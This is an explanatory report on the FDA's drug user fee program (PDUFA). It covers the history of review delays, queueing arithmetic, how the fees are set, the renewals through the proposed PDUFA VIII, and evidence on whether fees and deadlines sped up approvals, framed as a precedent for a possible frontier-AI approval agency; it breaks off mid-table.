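# Industry fees and review deadlines at premarket approval agencies, and whether such an agency could keep pace with frontier AI

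## What is premarket approval, and why do applications pile up?

Premarket approval bars a company from selling a product until a public agency has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. Governments apply it to products whose faults buyers cannot easily detect and whose failures can kill, such as new medicines, airliner designs and nuclear reactors. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. Since 1992, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies have paid the agency fees for that work, and the agency has promised to meet review deadlines in return. Supporters credit this arrangement with ending years of delay, while critics suspect that it made the agency hasty or too friendly to the industry. People who want a similar rule for the most capable AI models now look to the FDA's experience, because an AI agency would also have to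 review products about as fast as companies make them, and somebody would have to pay the reviewers.

### The path of one drug

Ansaid, an arthritis painkiller, spent so long at the FDA that members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to find out why. GAO's *FDA Premarket Approval of Ansaid* (1992) gives a date for each step, so the drug is a useful example.

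A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA a summary of that work and a plan for clinical trials, the studies in humans. Unless the FDA judges the plan unsafe, the trials may start 31 days later, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995). They have three phases. The FDA says phase 1 usually enrolls 20 to 80 people, phase 2 a few dozen to about 300, and phase 3 several hundred to about 3,000. Upjohn ran 37 trials of Ansaid between 1974, when the drug was patented, and March 1982, when the company applied for approval. That took about eight years, close to the average of seven for similar drugs.

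The request is a new drug application. FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients, explains that the application must contain reports on all the studies of the drug, the proposed label and directions for use. FDA staff have 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. If it is, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and a supervisor in each discipline checks their work. Inspectors visit clinics that ran the trials to look for invented or withheld data, and they visit the factory that will make the drug.

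Reviewers read a company's application and also redo parts of its analysis. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a page from an FDA handbook, describes a medical reviewer who recalculates a drug's effect in a group of patients that the company never analysed separately, or who disagrees with the company about which patients should count and tests its claims again. At the end, the team has to judge whether the drug works for its proposed use and whether it is safe. Every drug has side effects, so "safe" means that the risks are reasonable given the size of the expected benefit, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002).

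According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, a manufacturer must submit an application that demonstrates a drug's safety and effectiveness before marketing it. The burden of proof is on the company, so the FDA does not have to show that the drug is dangerous. The company designed the trials and holds the data, so it can produce the evidence far more cheaply than anyone else. Nobody else has much reason to pay for a large trial of a product that only one firm may sell. If the evidence is thin, the drug stays off the market. But the company also cannot sell the drug, and patients cannot buy it, while the application waits to be read, so during that time a delay has the same effect as a refusal.

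The review ends with a letter. In the 1980s the FDA could approve the drug, call it "approvable" if the company settled certain issues, or call it "not approvable" and list the reasons. Today a single "complete response letter" replaces the last two. A company that receives an unfavourable letter can answer the objections and resubmit. Upjohn received its not-approvable letter in December 1982, nine months after applying, with a 13-page list of deficiencies. It replied in May 1983, and the FDA approved its drug in October 1988.

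Much of the confusion in arguments about the FDA comes from mixing up review time and approval time. Review time is how long the agency takes to act in one review cycle, meaning one pass of an application from submission to a letter. Approval time runs from the first submission to approval, which can take several cycles, and includes the months the company spends preparing its answers. Ansaid's first review time was nine months, but its approval time was 79 months. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, liken the difference to academic publishing, where a journal may promptly reply "revise and resubmit" and still take years to print the article. They add that approval time matters to patients, while review time is the part the agency can control. Second cycles remain common. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2022, the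 FDA approved 52 per cent of standard ones and 81 per cent of priority ones in the first cycle.

### The FDA before 1992

The FDA had a legal deadline long before companies paid it fees. It had 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing (GAO, *FDA Drug Approval*, 1980), but in practice it took far longer. Berndt and colleagues found that drugs approved between 1979 and 1986 took a mean of 33.6 months and a median of 27.1. For drugs approved between 1987 and 1992, the mean was 28.2 months, more than four times the legal limit, and the median was 23.8. A minority of very slow cases raised the means. Approval times were already falling before the fee law, which makes it harder to judge what that law achieved.

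Ansaid's 79 months show where some of that time went. When Upjohn resubmitted in May 1983, it also applied to sell another painkiller, Nuprin, without a prescription. The FDA did not have the staff to review both, so Ansaid waited a year while the reviewers worked on Nuprin. The agency's chief medical reviewer said Upjohn had agreed to put Nuprin first, Upjohn said it would never have volunteered to do so, and GAO found no written record either way. Over the next two years, the same group investigated severe and sometimes fatal reactions to other drugs in Ansaid's class. It also approved four applications for drugs with higher therapeutic potential and 22 based on published research, and reviewed 400 label changes for drugs already on sale.

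Upjohn had its own reason to blame the agency, since it wanted a 53-month extension of its patent. Part of the delay was also deliberate caution, because the reactions led reviewers to demand more data from every maker of such drugs. The year the application spent waiting behind Nuprin is harder to justify as caution, and FDA officials told the auditors that such choices were not unusual.

Applications piled up because the FDA was short of staff. GAO's *FDA Resources* (1989) found that the agency's workforce had shrunk by 7.5 per cent since 1980 while new laws and public health crises added to its duties. The FDA estimated that it needed more than 2,000 extra positions, though GAO found its management data too inconsistent to substantiate the estimate. The administration's budget for 1990 left the agency about 1,800 positions short of its stated needs. Meanwhile the industry's research spending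 rose from $4.1 billion in 1985 to $8.1 billion in 1990, according to an FDA study reported in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. FDA's 2005 white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, describes the earlier process as "understaffed, unpredictable and slow" and says that the agency could not afford a computer for every reviewer.

The usual explanation is that the work outgrew the appropriations, the money Congress votes each year. The *Primer* from American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, gives this explanation and says the number of applications was rising. But GAO's count shows a drop, at least at the end of the period, from 142 new drug applications in 1987 to 103 in 1992. The reviewers' other work may have grown, including the label changes and safety investigations that held up Ansaid, and so may the amount of science in each application.

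In 1980 GAO reported that other countries approved some important drugs sooner than the United States, a gap critics came to call the "drug lag". The FDA later estimated that only about 8 per cent of new drugs between 1980 and 1992 reached the American market first. That figure reflects companies' choices about where to apply first as well as the agency's speed, so it probably overstates the agency's share of the lag.

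The AIDS epidemic made the complaint urgent. Activists occupied the FDA in October 1988, when AZT, approved the year before, was the only successful treatment. *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations*, from the think tank Third Way, credits the protest with pushing the agency to put AIDS drugs first and to let dying patients try experimental ones. But the FDA approved only two more AIDS drugs between 1988 and 1992. That number depended on how many drugs companies had ready to submit as well as on how fast the FDA reviewed them, but the activists concluded that the agency needed more money and began to lobby for it.

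Reviewers were also under less pressure to hurry than one might expect. Berndt and colleagues cite economists and political scientists who argue that FDA staff fear approving a bad drug much more than delaying a good one. Congress can summon officials over a drug that harmed people, but patients seldom know when a delay in approving a useful drug has harmed them.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Review delays do not grow in proportion to a shortage of reviewers, so an agency 5 per cent short of reviewers should not be expected to run about 5 per cent late. Two formulas show why.

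Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, links the size of a pile to the time things spend in it:

applications in hand = arrivals per year × years each one stays

The average number of open applications equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the average number of years each stays open. If 100 arrive each year and each stays open for two years, 200 are open at a time. This holds regardless of the order in which reviewers work or how irregularly applications arrive, provided the backlog isn't growing or shrinking over the long run. By GAO's count, the 142 applications from 1987 took an average of 33 months to reach a final decision. If every year had been like 1987, about 390 applications would have been open at once, some with reviewers and some back with the companies. The 103 applications from 1992 took an average of 18 months, which gives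 about 155 open at once.

Little's law does not explain why the stay is long. For that one needs a model of the office, and the simplest has a single review team that takes files in order of arrival. Files arrive at random, at an average rate of A per year, and the team can finish C per year if it always has work. Call the average time in the system T. A new file finds, on average, A × T files ahead of it, by Little's law. Each of those takes 1/C of a year, and so does the new file itself. Hence T = (A × T + 1)/C, and solving for T gives

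average time in the system = 1/(C − A)

What counts is the gap between capacity and arrivals, and a gap can shrink to almost nothing while both numbers barely move. With capacity for 25 reviews a year:

| Arrivals per year | Share of capacity in use | Average time in the system | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 1.2 months | 1.5 |
| 20 | 80% | 2.4 months | 4 |
| 22 | 88% | 4 months | 7.3 |
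| 24 | 96% | 12 months | 24 |

Going from 20 arrivals to 24 adds a fifth to the workload and multiplies the delay by five. The office with 24 arrivals still has enough reviewers to do all its work, but it cannot save their idle time for busier weeks. When three files arrive together, the reviewers have hardly any spare time to catch up.

By the same calculation, if arrivals stay at 24, paying for one more review a year cuts the average time from twelve months to six. Paying for five more instead cuts it to two months.

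Real drug agencies differ from this model, in which one team finishes 25 reviews a year by spending two weeks on each. A real review takes months of specialist work, and many teams work in parallel. Applications still wait longer for a free team as arrivals approach capacity, but the review time is added to that wait, and extra teams do not shorten it. The model also assumes that review times vary a great deal. If every review took equally long, the wait before a review starts would be half as long. The figures are also long-run averages, and an office with 24 arrivals a year and capacity for 25 would need decades to reach its average, so its delays over any few years could be much better or much worse. If arrivals exceed capacity, there is no long-run average, and the backlog grows every year by the difference.

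Two features of the real FDA help to explain the 1980s. First, reviewers put important drugs ahead of the queue, so a shortage of reviewers mainly delays the rest. GAO found that applications with priority status reached approval ten months sooner than standard ones. Ansaid had the lowest of the three priority grades then in use. Second, unfavourable letters create more work, because the files come back. An agency that receives 16 new applications a year and returns half of them once has 24 reviews to do.

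It is uncertain how much of the delay before 1992 was this kind of waiting. For approved applications submitted from 1987 to 1992, GAO attributed about a fifth of the time to the companies and the rest to the FDA, but the FDA's share includes both reviewing and waiting. More staff could cut the waiting much only in an office that was close to its limit. Capacity for one extra review a year halves the delay in the office with 24 arrivals but saves only about three days in the one with 15. The FDA of the 1980s looks much more like the office with 24 arrivals, since it had to put off reviewing one painkiller for a year to review another. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

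## What did drug companies get for their fees?

Drug companies got more reviewers and a goal date for each application, by which the FDA would aim to decide on it, but no promise of approval. Under PDUFA, the FDA negotiates its deadlines and other goals with the companies that pay these user fees, and sets them out in a commitment letter. The act lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and each renewal comes with a new letter and new fee rules. The current version, PDUFA VII, runs until fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027.

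### Who pays

Companies pay an application fee once, on submitting a new drug for review, and a program fee every year for each approved product they sell. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, the agency's guide for companies, lists the rates:

| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that does not | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
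| Program fee, per product per year | $442,213 | $416,857 |

The FDA charges a program fee for each strength of a drug, so a company that sells a tablet in three strengths owes three fees, about $1.25 million a year. The FDA charges at most five of these fees a year per application. By the third year on the market, the maker of a drug in five strengths has paid more in program fees than it paid for the application.

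Many applicants pay less or nothing. A drug for a rare disease owes no application fee unless the company also wants to sell it for a common disease. A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee on its first application, and the agency can also waive fees to protect public health or when a fee would seriously hinder innovation. Requests to change a drug already on sale, called supplements, are free. The program fee stops once the FDA lists an equivalent product from another maker, so most of the money comes from companies whose drugs do not yet face generic copies.

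The exemptions greatly reduce the number of full application fees the FDA collects. In fiscal 2024 its two review centres received 127 original applications, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but it collected the equivalent of only about 53 full fees.

### From a revenue target to a fee

The FDA does not work out what a review costs and send the company a bill. It starts from the total it may collect in a year, which follows from a base amount and a set of adjustments that Congress wrote into the law. The fiscal 2026 notice shows each step:

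| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base revenue | $1,434,377,467 |
| Inflation, at 5.0313 per cent | + $72,167,833 |
| Hiring and retention | + $4,000,000 |
| Forecast change in workload | $0 |
| Extra posts under PDUFA VII | + $4,864,860 |
| Change to the cash reserve | $0 |
| Other direct costs of PDUFA VII | + $40,627,674 |
| Target, rounded to the nearest thousand | $1,556,038,000 |

Most of the inflation figure reflects pay. The average cost of an FDA employee had risen by 5.45 per cent a year, and pay made up 63 per cent of the cost of drug review, which gives 3.43 points. The remaining 1.60 points come from consumer prices around Washington. For the workload step, the agency forecasts the number of applications, meetings and other tasks, then estimates the staff they will require and what those staff will cost. For fiscal 2026 it concluded that the money it already expected would cover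 any extra staff. The reserve step keeps enough unspent fees to cover 10 to 14 weeks of spending. The FDA expected to hold 10.28 weeks, which is within that range, so it did not change the target.

The law then divides the target. Application fees must raise 20 per cent and program fees 80 per cent. To set the application fee, the FDA divides its 20 per cent by the average number of full fees it received over the ten most recent complete years. An application without clinical data counts as half, and one that the agency refuses to file counts as a quarter, because the company gets most of its money back. The sum for fiscal 2026 is

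20% × $1,556,038,000 = $311,207,600

$311,207,600 ÷ 66.4689 applications = $4,682,003

The program fee is calculated the same way. PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*, a summary of the notice, puts the number of program fees at 2,815. Dividing the remaining $1,244,830,400 by that number gives a fee of $442,213.

An applicant's fee therefore rises when fewer other companies apply, as well as when the agency's budget grows. The ten-year average changes slowly. It was 66 for fiscal 2026, but the last three years in it had 45, 50 and 53. If fiscal 2026 brought only as many applications as fiscal 2024, application fees would raise about $250 million, which is $61 million less than planned and about 4 per cent of the whole target. The gap would have been about 10 per cent if application fees supplied half of the money, so the agency has good reason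 to rely on fees from products already on sale.

The base rose to $1,515,410,160 in fiscal 2027, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). That equals the fiscal 2026 total before the last item in the table. Yet the application fee fell by 1.7 per cent and the program fee by 5.7 per cent. Lachman Consultants (2026), a regulatory consultancy, suggests the fees may have fallen because of the government's 2025 staff cuts or a recovery in the number of paying applications.

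The recovery is an unlikely explanation under the fee formula. Moving the ten-year window forward removes 2015, which had 82 paying applications, so the average could rise only if 2025 had more than 82. A smaller revenue target is a better explanation. If the number of program fees stayed near 2,815, the target was about $1.47 billion, and the application fee then implies about 55 paying applications in 2025, close to the year before. The reserve rule may have reduced the target, since the FDA must lower its fees when it holds enough unspent money to cover more than 14 weeks of operations, and it spends less after losing staff.

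### Protecting the taxpayers' share

Industry fees supplement the FDA's appropriations and "by statute cannot replace" them (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*, 2026). Without this rule, Congress would be tempted to cut the appropriations and let the industry make up the difference, leaving the agency with no more reviewers than before.

The act enforces the rule by making the fees conditional on public money. Congress must first authorise the FDA to collect and spend the fees in its annual appropriations act. It must also give the agency at least as much for salaries and expenses, excluding fees, as it gave in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. Finally, the FDA may spend fees on drug review only if it also spends at least as much public money on that work as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. If Congress cut the appropriation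 below its inflation-adjusted 1997 level, the agency would have to refund the fees too.

If Congress is late with the appropriations act, companies do not owe their program fees until it passes. The FDA still holds $78,850,995 in fees that it collected before 2010 and cannot spend because no appropriation covers them.

But the floor is based on the 1997 amount and does not rise with the agency's workload. When the work grows, Congress can legally keep the appropriation at the floor and leave fees to pay for nearly all of the growth. The conditions therefore prevent Congress from simply replacing public money with fees, but they allow the industry's share of the cost to rise.

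Another safeguard is that the company pays the application fee on submission, before anyone knows the outcome. If the FDA declines the drug, it keeps the fee, and the company owes nothing more when it resubmits. If the agency refuses to file the application, it refunds 75 per cent, so at the fiscal 2027 rate the company loses about $1.15 million. The consultant Steven Grossman said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the deal "buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers" but not approval.

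The FDA has little to gain financially from approving any particular drug. Companies owe program fees only on approved drugs, but the agency's fee revenue target stays the same however many drugs it approves, so an extra product on the market mostly lowers the next year's fee for all the others. The FDA does need the fee program as a whole to continue, and that depends on Congress renewing the law every five years.

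### The clock

Suppose a company submits a drug with a new active ingredient on 1 October 2026. The FDA's 60-day check for completeness ends on 30 November, and the review period then begins. A standard review is meant to take ten months, so the goal date is 30 September 2027. A priority review is meant to take six months, so the goal date is 30 May 2027. The FDA gives priority mainly to drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition, but some companies obtain it with a voucher, which they can buy from another firm. Counted from submission, the goals are twelve months for a standard review and eight months for a priority review.

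If the FDA has approved a drug's active ingredient before, the ten- or six-month review period usually starts when the application arrives, so a standard review should end two months sooner than it would for a new ingredient.

The FDA's commitment letter for the current period, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, commits the agency to "review and act on" 90 per cent of applications within these times, so it can be late with one application in ten and still meet its goal. Companies gained a deadline that the agency had the staff to meet, though the standard goal is about twice as long as the 180-day legal deadline that the FDA missed so often in the 1980s.

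The FDA "acts" on an application by sending either an approval or a complete response letter. Either one stops the review clock and counts as on time if sent by the deadline. Under today's rules, the FDA would have met its goal for the painkiller Ansaid, which it turned down after nine months and approved almost six years later.

After a complete response letter, the company can take as long as it needs to answer, and no review goal covers that time. Its resubmission gets a new goal date, two months away if the changes are small and six if they are large.

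When the FDA misses a goal date, the drug does not automatically become legal to sell, the company gets no refund, and the review continues until the agency acts. The commitment letter sets goals for the agency but gives companies no right to a decision by the goal date. The FDA must report its results to Congress every year, and a poor record would weaken its position when Congress and the industry next discuss renewing the fee program. This puts pressure on the agency as a whole over several years, but a company with one late application can do little except ask when to expect a decision.

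The FDA may also extend the goal date by three months if the company submits a major amendment during the review, such as a large new analysis. A decision within the longer period still counts as on time.

Under these rules, a reviewer who still has doubts on the goal date can recommend approval, recommend a complete response letter, or let the date pass. Only letting the date pass counts as missing the goal. On paper, then, the deadline does not favour approval, although a complete response letter means more work for the same office when the company resubmits.

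### Six renewals

The 1992 act dealt mainly with delays in review. The FDA agreed to work through its backlog and, by 1997, to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within twelve months of submission and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. The full application fee was $100,000 in the first year. Today's fee is 46 times that, without adjusting for inflation.

Congress renewed the act in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The 1997 renewal, PDUFA II, cut the standard review goal from twelve months to ten in stages. It also set deadlines for the FDA to hold meetings that companies requested in the years before they applied, and to answer their questions about planned trials. A company could now find out early whether the agency would accept a trial's design, instead of learning this from an unfavourable letter years later.

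This advice has become a large part of what the fees buy. In fiscal 2024, the FDA received 127 original applications and handled 4,951 requests for industry meetings, or 39 per application, answering some only in writing. It also received 3,296 requests to change how a company makes a drug and 1,108 to change a label, and it had nearly 12,000 active files on drugs in trials. Dividing total fees by the number of new drugs therefore greatly overstates the cost of a review.

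PDUFA III, in 2002, first let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs' safety after approval. Before that, the law limited fees to work on applications, so the industry paid for faster approvals while monitoring for side effects depended on appropriations. Under the 2002 renewal, the FDA could use fees to collect and review safety reports only on drugs approved from October 2002 onwards, and only for up to three years after approval. The renewal also let the fee target rise with the agency's workload, which earlier rules had not allowed in the same way.

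In 2007, PDUFA IV removed the three-year limit and added money for drug safety. By then Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, a widely used painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Congress also gave the FDA new powers to order safety studies and label changes after approval. For the program's first ten years, fees paid only for faster reviews, which matters in any argument about whether the program made drugs less safe.

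PDUFA V, in 2012, set the current review clock for drugs with new active ingredients. The ten months now start at the end of the filing check instead of at submission, which in effect gave reviewers two more months. In return, the FDA agreed to update companies halfway through a review and to meet with them near its end, so that they would learn of problems while there was still time to fix them.

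Until PDUFA VI changed the fee structure in 2017, the industry paid one third of the total through fees on applications, one third through fees on factories and one third through fees on products. PDUFA VI ended fees for supplements and introduced the program fee, with 20 per cent of the total to come from application fees and 80 per cent from program fees. It also led to the present method of forecasting workload, which the FDA first used to set the fees for fiscal 2021.

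PDUFA VII, the 2022 renewal, paid for more staff to review cell and gene therapies and started several pilot programs. One let a company submit an application in two parts, the second within about two months of the first (Citeline, *PDUFA VII Commitment Letter Outlines Real-Time Review Expansion, Hiring Goals*), so that reviewers could start on the data before the whole file was ready. The renewal also funded work on the safety of medicines in pregnancy (Citeline, *PDUFA VII Will Fund Pregnancy Postmarket Safety Update, Sentinel Upgrades, REMS Standardization*) and set deadlines for reviewing how companies measure the results of the safety programs required for some risky drugs.

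### PDUFA VIII

In August 2026, the FDA published its proposed commitment letter for fiscal 2028 to 2032. The goals for new drug applications are unchanged, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *PDUFA VIII*. The FDA has had review deadlines for more than thirty years, and the proposal mostly aims to reduce the number of applications that need a second review cycle.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls factory problems a leading cause of complete response letters, in which the FDA declines to approve a drug, even when the clinical data are strong. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a proposed remedy. A company could meet the FDA about its factories three to six months before applying. After an inspection, the FDA would warn the company if the findings might lead to an unfavourable letter, and the company could ask for a meeting to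 explain its repairs. The FDA could then extend the goal date for its decision once, by three months.

The extension could benefit a company whose only problem is its factory. Today such a company may receive a complete response letter, repair the plant, resubmit and wait up to six months for an answer. With the extension, it might get approval within three months of the original date. The change would also make the FDA look more punctual, because a review that ran three months over would still count as on time. Comparisons of the FDA's punctuality before and after 2027 will need to count the extensions separately.

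The FDA would also hire an outside contractor to study first review cycles and recommend ways to reduce complete response letters, missed goal dates and extensions. The interim report would be due by 31 March 2030 and the final one by 31 March 2032, too late to change much within the period. The Chamber complains that too many complete response letters go to applications that the FDA could ultimately approve. Such cases are weak evidence of needless delay, since a drug may win approval in its second cycle only because the letter made the company supply better data.

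Other, smaller changes would let companies flag the plans for their most important trials for quicker comment, and would require the FDA to give a specific reason when it offers a written reply to a company that wanted to meet in person. The agency would drop the scheme for two-part applications and another on manufacturing, after finding some of the pilot schemes underused or overtaken by newer arrangements.

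Fee revenue would shrink slightly. *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports a net cut of $48.3 million in base revenue, with about $56.0 million in administrative savings partly offset by about $7.8 million for new posts. The FDA would set aside enough money to restore the program's staffing to its fiscal 2025 level, and could spend it only on hiring and keeping review staff. An outside assessment of the program's efficiency could lead to further changes in revenue from fiscal 2030.

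The letter does not cover changes to the fees, which need legislation. Under the proposal, a company would pay half the application fee if its application included data from at least one phase 1 trial in the United States that began after 1 October 2027. Only US companies could get the small-business waiver. A company that had paid no application fee for an orphan drug would owe half a fee when it first applied to sell the drug for a common disease, which would partly restore the supplement fee that Congress dropped in 2017.

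The discount for US trials would use the fee for a purpose unrelated to the cost of review. If Congress keeps the present formula, the agency would still have to raise the same total, so companies that run their early trials abroad would pay more.

The two main industry associations, PhRMA and BIO, support the agreement. The FDA held a public meeting about it on 16 September 2026 and set a deadline of 16 October for comments. The agency must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, and PDUFA VII expires on 30 September 2027. In its letter of 14 October, the Chamber urged Congress to pass the renewal well before then. Without a new law, the FDA could not collect fees after PDUFA VII expires. It would have its appropriation and whatever remained of its reserve, which the fiscal 2026 rules cap at 14 weeks of spending.

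## Did fees and deadlines make reviews faster?

Drug approvals became much faster after 1992, and the fee program probably caused more than half of the improvement, most of it in the first five years. The FDA now decides about 96 per cent of new applications by the goal date, but it approves only about 70 per cent of them in the first review cycle, so a drug can reach patients late even when the agency meets every deadline.

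### Approval times from 1979 to 2025

Berndt and colleagues have the longest run of comparable figures. They found that the median approval time fell from 23.8 months for 1987 to 1992 to 15.2 months in the first five years of fees and 12.3 months in the next five. The mean also fell, to 18.6 and then 16.1 months. These figures combine standard and priority applications, so they would improve if the FDA simply gave more drugs priority. The table lists the two types separately. Its first two rows come from GAO and the others from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

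| Year of approval | Standard, median months | Priority, median months |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 | 21 |
| 2001 | 14 | 6 |
| Fiscal 2016 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| Fiscal 2019 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The 1993 figures make the later fall in approval times look larger than it was, because they cover drugs approved that year, some of which had been waiting since the 1980s. Old applications raise an agency's average approval time while it clears its backlog. In an earlier count by year of submission, GAO found that applications submitted in 1992 took an average of 19 months to be approved.

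Industry groups sometimes also exaggerate the fall by comparing an average with medians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce contrasts an average of more than 29 months before the fee law with medians of 12 and 8 months today, and calls the change a "direct result" of the program. The median for a standard drug still fell by half, from about 24 months to 12.

Most of the progress had happened by about 2000. Since 2001 the median time for standard drugs has fallen by about two months, and the median for priority drugs has risen by two. The GAO rows leave out biologics, medicines made from living sources, which took a median of 22 months in 2001. Including them would make the later progress on standard drugs look slightly better. The latest priority median, eight months from submission, matches the current goal for a priority drug with a new active ingredient. Reviewers seem to have used the two extra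 months that the 2012 renewal gave them.

The FDA spent $161 million in fees on drug review in 2001, and its fee revenue target for fiscal 2026 was almost ten times as much, without adjusting for inflation. Much of the new money pays for meetings and safety monitoring, so we shouldn't expect approval times to have fallen in proportion. But the later increases do not appear to have made approvals faster. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports that the median review time for novel drugs was 11.7 months in 2024 and had been rising slowly.

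The FDA has a better record on review time. Of the applications it received in fiscal 2024, it acted on time on 38 of 40 for priority drugs with new ingredients, and on 27 of the 29 for standard drugs with new ingredients that it had decided or should have decided. For drugs with previously approved ingredients, it was late on one of 56 decisions. It met all ten of its review goals for that year's submissions, up from eight of ten for the previous year's.

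### How much of the fall did the fee law cause?

Because approval times were already falling before 1992, Berndt and colleagues tried to remove the earlier trend. They collected 662 approved drugs whose makers had applied between October 1979 and September 2002, about half of them before the fee law, and fitted this equation:

ln(approval time) = constant − 0.0171 × (years since 1979) − 0.0807 × (years of the program, if filed under PDUFA I) − 0.0367 × (years of the program, if filed under PDUFA II) + effects of the drug's own features

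The left side is a logarithm, so each coefficient is roughly a percentage change per year. The first is the trend before the program, a fall of about 1.7 per cent a year. The next two measure how much faster times fell once the program existed. The drug's features include its therapeutic class, whether it had priority and whether it treated a rare disease. Controlling for these features matters because pressure over AIDS had already led the FDA to favour certain drugs. A priority drug took 61 per cent as long as a standard one with the same other features.

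To estimate the effect of the law, the economists set the two program terms to zero and let only the old trend run. Approval time then drifts from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. With the program terms restored, it falls to 14.2. The law therefore gets credit for about six of the ten months, or 62 per cent. For 1991 to 1997 alone, the share is 80 per cent. (The paper's abstract puts the fall without the law at 6 per cent, which must be a misprint for the 16 per cent in the text.)

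The 62 per cent estimate is uncertain because the old trend has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 3.3 per cent a year. At 3.3 per cent, approval times would have reached about 17 months by 2002 without the law, which would then account for only about a quarter of the fall, compared with nearly all of it at 0.1 per cent. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much the estimate depends on a slow trend that the economists had to extend for a decade.

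The result for the second five years is weaker still. The equation applies the PDUFA II rate to every year since 1992, ignoring the faster PDUFA I rate, so predicted approval time jumps from 14.8 months in 1997 to 17.6 in 1998, then declines to 14.2. Most of that jump comes from the form of the equation. In GAO's direct count, by contrast, the median for standard drugs with new ingredients rose from 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2000 and 2001. GAO sorted drugs by year of approval and the economists by year of filing, which explains some of the difference. A drug filed in 2002 and still undecided in May 2004 could not appear in the economists' data, which makes the last years look faster than they were and may explain more of the difference. The economists added 13 late approvals to reduce this problem.

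The economists also tested whether the FDA slowed down when it had no confirmed commissioner. In some versions of the test, the old trend disappears and the estimated effect of the law grows. They called these results fragile. One result implies that any vacancy during a review lengthens it by 48 per cent, which they thought implausible. A slow review has more time to overlap with a vacancy, so the association could appear even if vacancies caused no delay.

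The program did not noticeably shorten the clinical trials that come before an application. Trials typically take two to four times as long as the approval process, so even the full ten-month reduction was a modest part of the time it takes a drug to get from first human trial to pharmacy.

### More reviewers or firmer deadlines?

The equation cannot separate the effect of the fees from that of the deadlines, because both began in 1992. Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA*, credits the program with a 50 per cent increase in review speed and notes that many people wondered how changing the source of funding could have such a large effect.

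One answer is that the change also brought a lot more funding. According to GAO, spending on drug review rose from $120 million in 1992 to $232 million in 1997, and fees supplied three quarters of the increase. Review staff grew from about 1,300 in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001. A deadline alone had not been enough in the 1980s, when the FDA regularly missed its 180-day legal limit.

In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) tested the staffing explanation on 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff, and the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. If so, Congress could have made reviews just as fast by funding the staff with taxes.

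The estimate of 3.3 months saved per hundred reviewers cannot hold over a large range. The fee program added about 1,000 reviewers by GAO's count, which would have cut 33 months from a process that took about 28 on average. The first hires probably helped far more than the later ones, as one would expect in an office near its limit. Staff numbers rose as the deadlines came in after 1992, so the estimate may include some of the deadlines' effect. It also ignores the possibility that a faster FDA attracts more applications and so more work. Carpenter wrote in *Commands and Estimates*, a note on the study's statistics, that he was still building models in which the number of applications responds to the agency's behaviour.

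The effects of staffing and deadlines would be easier to separate if one changed while the other stayed the same. The government's staff cuts of 2025 come close to this, because the deadlines in the commitment letter did not change. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) reports an analysis by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, which found that the FDA missed 11 per cent of its goal dates in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 per cent. The bank linked the delays to strain within the agency, including problems with staffing and inspections. This supports the view that deadlines work only if the agency has enough staff to meet them. However, one quarter contains few decisions, and the FDA's median approval times for fiscal 2025 did not change.

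The 1997 renewal, with its shorter standard goal and new meeting deadlines, is closer to the other case, although staff grew then as well. Spending on drug review rose by about 40 per cent between 1997 and 2001, yet approval of standard drugs with new ingredients slowed. The meetings took up some of the new capacity. Reviewers told GAO that a typical meeting during clinical trials involved 17 of them and that a full meeting, with every discipline represented, took 125 to 545 hours of staff time. The FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings in 2001. If all had been full meetings, they would have occupied about 105 to 465 of the 2,300 staff for the year.

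The workload may also have driven people away. GAO compared how many scientists left the FDA each year with losses at two other public health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for 1998 to 2000:

| Occupation | FDA | CDC | NIH | Whole government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
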